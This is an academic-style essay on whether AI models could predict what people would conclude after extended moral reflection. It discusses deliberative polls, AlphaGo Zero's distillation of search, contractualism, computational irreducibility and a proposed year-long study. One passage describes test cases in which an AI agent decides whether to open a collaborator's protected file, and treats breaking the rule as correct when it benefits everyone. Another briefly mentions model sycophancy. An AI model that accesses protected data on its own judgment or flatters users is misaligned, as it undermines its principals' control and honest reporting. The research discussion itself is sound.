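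Researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Participants rated policy proposals before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the average changes in ratings of 65 proposals with the changes in four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

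The conversations on policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of participants said they had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in these conversations. This association was statistically significant for questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel, but Hewitt and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the groups. The six models had very similar effects.

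Talking to a model increased the spread of opinion, raising the standard deviation of people's ratings by 0.10 or 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas deliberation in the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change in the conversations. One possible reason for these differences, which Hewitt and colleagues did not test, is the models' sycophancy.

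A ten-minute chat and a long deliberation can therefore move average opinion in similar directions while affecting disagreement differently. This suggests that the direction of change depends partly on the topic and not only on who takes part, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting deliberation. It doesn't show that the models could have predicted the changes, because nobody tested them on this.

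Using the polls as a yardstick also means assuming that they moved opinion in a good direction. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that organisers have to choose the briefing material and that a model might sometimes give users better information than a poll did. They therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

### Two readings of the evidence

These findings may mean that moral views change little with reflection, so a person's initial judgment is a fair guide to their considered one. The best support comes from Stanley and colleagues, whose participants mostly kept their first decisions even after reading only opposing reasons. The small net changes in the dumbfounding studies and in Manchester are also consistent with this reading, as are the failed replications of the 2012 paper, which had looked like good evidence that a short period of reflection matters.

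But all of this evidence covers minutes or days, and a slow change could be undetectable over such a short time. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a national referendum rejected women's suffrage, and in 1971 about two thirds accepted it. The no-change baseline would have been wrong about the second vote by about 33 points. Yet if the shift was spread evenly over the twelve years, it was less than 3 points a year. A random sample of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4 points, so even a year-long study could easily have missed the change.

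On the other reading, hours of thought are not enough, because the changes that matter most take years or generations. A group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, but Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire until 1833. No study of individuals could have observed the whole change, because it took longer than a lifetime.

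History is good evidence that current moral opinion can be a poor guide to later opinion, but much weaker evidence about the effects of reflection. Over 145 years, a population's views can change because new people replace the old, even if nobody changes their mind. Replacement can't fully explain the change in Switzerland, because most of the men who could vote in 1971 had been old enough to vote in 1959. But by 1971 several cantons had given women the vote, so men had seen women voting in practice as well as heard the arguments. Moral opinion can also change for the worse, as it did in the early twentieth century when many educated people came to support eugenics, including compulsory sterilisation.

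The two readings are compatible if short reflection changes little and long reflection changes a lot. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to years of study and discussion or to a comparison group. The studies above randomly assigned people only to minutes of thought or a few sessions of discussion. For changes over generations, researchers have only historical records, which can't separate the effect of thinking from the effects of new experiences, new laws and new people.

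## Whether a model could stand in for extended reflection

Nobody can carry out a thousand years of moral thinking to find out what it would conclude. A model would have to reach that conclusion, or come close, without most of the thinking. Computers already do something similar in board games, where a program that chooses a move without looking ahead can play almost as well as one that works through many possible continuations.

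### Fast approximations of slow search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, plays Go by combining a neural network with a search (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, then favours the moves it has explored most. In the first training run, each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds.

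The network learns to give the search's answer straight away. Let *p* be the network's probability for a move and π the search's probability for the same move. Let *v* be the network's estimate of the result and *z* the actual result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where the sum covers all the moves. (There is also a small penalty that discourages overfitting.) The squared part falls when the network forecasts the winner more accurately. The rest falls when its instant choices become more like the choices that the search reached. A better network then makes the next searches stronger, and those provide better examples for the network. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar loop for the board game Hex, with the network as an apprentice and the search as the expert it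 imitates.

Silver and colleagues tested how well the trained network played without searching ahead. It was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion, was rated 3,144. By those ratings, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

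With five seconds of search per move, however, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the full program would beat its own network more than 100,000 times for every loss. The network had learned much of what the slow process could do but still played far worse. In chess, too, the strongest engines combine learned estimates with search, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

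Another reason to hope for a shortcut is that the end of a process is sometimes predictable even when the path is not. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, although its route depends on tiny details of how it was released. Jury deliberation is a modest example, because most verdicts can be predicted from the first ballot without knowing what the jurors will say to one another.

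### Correcting judgments for ignorance and bias

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest building a model of a surgeon's moral judgments and using it to predict what he would say if he were not ignorant, confused or biased. Their example is a kidney surgeon who had to choose a transplant recipient at 3 a.m., a few minutes after waking up. They take the idea partly from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

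They regard a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming Marshall's claim. The Manchester deliberative poll is less encouraging. Average support for the death penalty barely changed after a weekend of discussion, though the event covered crime in general rather than the facts Marshall had in mind.

The starting point would be a model like those in the kidney studies, to which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest several corrections:

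- For bias, hide features such as race that people agree should not count. Then compare the chances of otherwise similar black and white patients, in case a feature such as their postcode lets the bias back in.
- For ignorance, give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
- For confusion, vary the number of features per patient, for example from three to nine, and look for features that sway people only when there is a lot to read.
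- For framing, learn how order and wording affect answers, and predict what someone who had seen both versions would say.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg aim to approximate the verdict of an ideal observer, who is informed, rational and impartial. They treat that verdict as evidence of what is right, not as a definition of it, and they leave the decision with the surgeon. If the model disagreed with him, he would have a reason to reconsider or ask for help.

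They also address the worry that the researchers would be imposing their own values. Most people already criticise others for judging out of ignorance or prejudice, so the corrections apply standards that most people accept.

Researchers can test much of this by giving people the missing facts and checking whether the model predicted their new answers. These corrected judgments are a kind of deliberation outcome. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tried all of their methods.

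Prediction becomes harder as the corrected person becomes less like anyone who has been studied. Suppose 40 per cent of participants choose patient A with no extra information, 50 per cent with some and 55 per cent with a lot. With all the relevant information, the figure might level off at 58 per cent, rise to 70, or fall because of a fact the studies left out. The corrections may also interact. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg name six sources of error (ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias), which can be present or absent in 64 combinations. Measuring the effect of removing each one separately would not show the effect of removing all six.

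Some corrections to a moral judgment may not have a single result. Everyone in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study judged both trolley cases, but their answers still depended on which case came first. A forecast of what someone would say after seeing both cases may therefore have to specify the order. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also concede that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. If a patient's age matters to someone only when eight other features are listed, the data alone won't show whether that is a mistake.

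### Cheap approximations to agreement

Contractualism is the view that what is right depends on what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. In the ideal version, the parties are rational and have perfect information and unlimited time, so we can rarely work out what they would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement using methods that take less effort, and should spend more effort only when it is worthwhile.

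Having the people affected negotiate about the particular case takes the most effort of any method. A system could save effort by simulating the negotiation, reusing the result of an old one, or settling many cases at once, for example by adopting a general rule. Obeying a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" takes almost no effort, but it wrongly keeps out a doctor who arrives at an emergency in an ordinary car.

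Levine and colleagues measure the quality of an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain from it, a formula that comes from the mathematician John Nash. If Δ*uᵢ*(*xₘ*) is person *i*'s gain from the arrangement that method *m* produces, and *C* is the cost of using that method, the system should choose the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*xₘ*) × Δ*u*₂(*xₘ*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*xₘ*) − *C*

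Suppose two neighbours gain 3 and 4 if they follow a rule, and 4 each under an arrangement found by simulating a negotiation. The products of their gains are 12 and 16. If we deduct 1 for using the rule and 3 for running the simulation, the simulation is better by 13 to 11. But if all the gains are only a quarter as large, the products fall to 0.75 and 1. The rule is then better, because the simulation raises the product by only 0.25 and its deduction is larger by 2.

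To test the idea, Levine and colleagues wrote 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator nobody can reach. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker would gain much. They told four language models to follow the relevant rules, to simulate a bargain among the people affected, or to decide first which of these methods suited the case. In another prompt, they asked only for a verdict.

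All the models did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, following the rules gave low accuracy, while simulated bargaining was nearly perfect but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell between the two in both accuracy and the amount of text produced. The choice of method helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

The researchers also wrote the correct answers, deriving them from the bargain that the model is told to simulate in one of the prompts. The high scores are good evidence that models can carry out this reasoning and do worse when they skip it, but not that real people would have struck the same bargains. The simulated debates about the Shin-Kori reactors are a reason to check this, since they ended on the opposite side from the real panel.

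People can also agree to something without reflecting on it at length. In another of Levine and colleagues' examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours consent to a late New Year's Eve party. A system that predicted their consent would identify what they want now, not what they would want after years of thought. The formula could use their reflective preferences instead, but someone would have to know those preferences first.

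### What the Go network had to learn from

AlphaGo Zero's longer training run produced 29 million games, with a search result for every move and a winner for every game. The equivalent for extended reflection would be a large set of moral questions, each paired with the conclusions people reached after reflecting at length, but not one such example exists. Evans and colleagues struggled to collect enough judgments even though they wanted ones based on no more than a few minutes' thought.

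Developers could still copy the loop by having a language model reason at length about a moral question, training it to give its conclusion immediately, and repeating the process with the improved model. This might well produce a faster version of the model's own reasoning. But moral questions have no equivalent of *z*, the outcome of the game, so the squared term in the training formula would be missing. DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, regardless of what the network had predicted. Without a similar independent check, the loop could just reinforce whatever view the model started with. Jang and colleagues' agents mostly ended on one side even when they argued alone, which suggests that this is a real danger.

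Another of Silver and colleagues' results bears directly on the difference between predicting people's opinions and predicting what they would conclude after reflection. They trained a second network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but it chose worse moves, and the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

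The researchers could tell that the self-taught Go program's unusual moves were improvements because each game has a winner. If a model's moral verdicts differ from most people's, they might be more insightful, or they might be wrong. The model would predict snapshot judgments poorly in either case, so its accuracy on them can't be used to tell which is true.

### Asking a language model for a conclusion nobody has reached

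A language model asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers can draw on many correct proofs in its training text. But on what humanity would think about punishment after a thousand years of reflection, the training text has only essays, speculation and science fiction by people who had not done that reflection. A model that only predicts text would produce more of the same, and a better one would imitate it more convincingly.

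Companies train chat models further so that they do more than continue text. That training mostly rewards answers that meet present-day standards, as applied by human raters or other models. It includes no examples of what people would approve of after centuries of thought.

A model might nevertheless reach a new moral conclusion by reasoning. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professional players had not known, so training on familiar material isn't always a barrier to finding something new, though the comparison is loose because AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games. It would be hard to tell a moral discovery from a plausible invention. Researchers can test a new corner sequence by playing it, and they can check a new proof line by line. They can also find out whether people accept a new moral argument after hearing it, but people sometimes accept bad arguments. Agreement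 among several models would not add much evidence, because they have learned from much of the same text.

### Computational irreducibility

Some processes may have results that can't be worked out with substantially less computation than it takes to run the process step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls such processes computationally irreducible.

His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Suppose every cell copies the colour of its left-hand neighbour at each step. The pattern then moves one cell to the right each time. This process is reducible because anyone can find the row after a million steps by shifting the original a million cells.

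The automaton rule 110 is barely more complicated. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is. Yet with a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any calculation that a computer can. No one knows a general formula that gives the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

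If moral deliberation were irreducible in this sense, no model could predict the exact result of every possible deliberation without doing about as much computation as the deliberation itself. A fast enough computer could still simulate every step in less time than people need, which fits well with Yudkowsky's phrase about what people would want if they "thought faster."

Irreducibility would also allow rough forecasts. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of automata into blocks, replaced each block with a single new cell, and looked for a rule for the new cells. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that summarising the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton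 and then summarising. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary that follows a much simpler and more predictable rule.

Similarly, we can predict that a warm room will cool down if someone opens a window in winter, even though, according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of any one of its roughly 10²⁵ air molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

A summary is useful only if it keeps what the forecaster wants to know. It may be easy to forecast that people will still condemn torturing someone for fun after any amount of reflection, but impossible to forecast what they will think about a question that divides them now. Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose whichever summary of the automaton was predictable, but someone who wants to know whether euthanasia is acceptable can't switch to an easier question.

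Nobody has shown that moral deliberation is irreducible. To show this, someone would first have to describe it as a definite process with a rule for each step. People can do any calculation with enough time and paper, but that doesn't prove irreducibility, because their moral conclusions may depend on only a small part of what they can calculate. *Prediction* reports an argument that most complex systems are inherently unpredictable, but "most" there refers to a system picked at random from all possible ones, which human deliberation is not. The success of first ballots as predictors shows that at least one kind of deliberation allows a good rough forecast.

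### Whether there is a single endpoint

A forecast of where reflection ends also assumes that it ends somewhere in particular. Carlsmith questions this assumption in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, such as a version with all the relevant information and the ability to take it in. He was inclined to accept this view, but came to think it can't provide a single authoritative standard.

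One reason is that the result of reflection may depend on the path it takes. Two versions of the same person could eventually learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with different values. People's values often depend on their path in ordinary life too. For example, someone who falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics may read Seneca, make new friends and come to care about different things.

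The procedure matters too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether ideal reflection would include reading it. Afterwards he would think that the book had opened his eyes, but beforehand he might call it brainwashing. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure and finds problems with each:

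- The choice could rest on facts alone. But full information does not determine how much weight to give a general principle when it conflicts with an intuition about a case.
- The person's present attitudes could settle it. But people are often divided about how they want to reflect, and their present view of that may itself be a mistake.
- The person's idealised attitudes could settle it. But this is circular, and a procedure that turned someone into a fanatic could easily leave them in favour of that procedure.

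More reflection does not obviously help. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, one can reasonably ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

Carlsmith thinks idealised values may still be useful, because all reasonable procedures might lead to roughly the same place, or at least to results with a lot in common. He thinks hardly any plausible idealised version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about much else. A commenter on the essay suggests that reflection could proceed in small steps, with the person approving each one before the next begins, but accepts that this would eventually lead back to hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best.

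Partial agreement of this kind is a more realistic target for a surrogate model than a single final answer. A model could simulate many procedures and orders of learning and identify the conclusions that nearly all of them share. Where the conclusions differ, an accurate model would have to output several endpoints with a probability for each. Somebody would still have to decide which procedures to include, and that is partly a moral decision.

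Carlsmith's argument also implies that even a perfect forecast would not oblige a person to adopt the values it predicts. The altruist can be certain that the novel would convert him and still reasonably refuse to open it. Carlsmith writes that "[y]our counterfactual self does not bind you," and thinks a person could look at the resulting values and reject them even if every procedure led to them.

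### Errors over many stages

Path dependence also makes forecasting harder. Suppose reflection has 20 successive stages, and a model has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of predicting all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

If reflection converges, so that different routes lead to the same conclusion, a forecast can get an intermediate stage wrong and still reach the right endpoint. If the conclusion depends on the route, the same mistake may throw off every later prediction, because each would follow from a change of mind that the person never had.

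The table covers the range between these extremes. In every row, a correct forecast is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of going wrong at each stage. The rows differ in how likely a wrong forecast is to become correct again at each later stage.

| Chance of getting back on track at each stage | Right at stage 5 | Right at stage 20 | Right at stage 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full path dependence) | 77% | 36% | 8% |
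| 10% | 81% | 68% | 67% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 95% (earlier mistakes have no effect) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Even a weak tendency to converge makes a large difference, because accuracy levels off instead of falling towards zero. No study has estimated the figure in the left-hand column for moral reflection, and the existing experiments are too short to reveal it.

A model could also predict each stage with 95 per cent accuracy and still lack the skill needed to predict people's views many stages ahead. If one person in twenty changes their mind at each stage, a baseline that always predicts no change reaches the same accuracy without identifying anyone who will change. After 20 stages, that baseline would be right about only 36 per cent of people, assuming nobody returns to an earlier view.

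### A test over longer and longer spans

Researchers could measure that skill directly. They could ask a large group of people a set of moral questions, record their reasons, and then have them reflect on those questions for a year with a regular programme of reading and discussion. Participants would answer again after an hour, a day, a month and a year. A randomly assigned control group would answer at the same times without the programme.

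The model would receive each person's first answers and reasons. Its developers could train it on how those answers changed after an hour, a day and a month. They would have to submit their forecasts for the year-end survey before anyone collected its answers, and could not update the model in the meantime.

The score would be skill on change, and the control group would help researchers estimate its noise ceiling. If 200 of every 1,000 answers changed over the year among the reflecting participants and 120 of every 1,000 changed in the control group, much of the change may be noise or a response to events. Even an excellent model would then score well below 1.

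The trend across spans would matter more than any single score. Two invented sets of results show why:

| | Hour | Day | Month | Year (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Models A and B predict the effects of an hour's thought equally well. By the end of the year, Model B's predictions are less accurate than assuming that nobody's views change, so it would be unwise to rely on it over longer periods. Model A has learned something about how people's views develop that still holds over a period it wasn't trained on.

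The same study could test for path dependence by giving everyone the same material in randomly assigned orders. If the groups' answers differed after a month but had come together by the end of the year, that would be evidence of convergence. If the gap lasted or grew, a forecast would need to account for the order, and a single endpoint would look doubtful.

Such a study would be expensive, and the people most willing to stay for a year might not be typical. At three hours a week, participants would spend only about 156 hours on the programme over the year, so researchers should report the hours as well as the dates.

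A good result would support only a limited extrapolation. The test covers a year, twelve times the longest span in the training data, but a thousand years is a thousand times as long as that. We might place some trust in Model A's predictions of people's views after five or ten years of similar reflection. Over centuries, people would meet arguments and ways of life that no participant had encountered, and we could not tell from a year of steady scores how they would respond.
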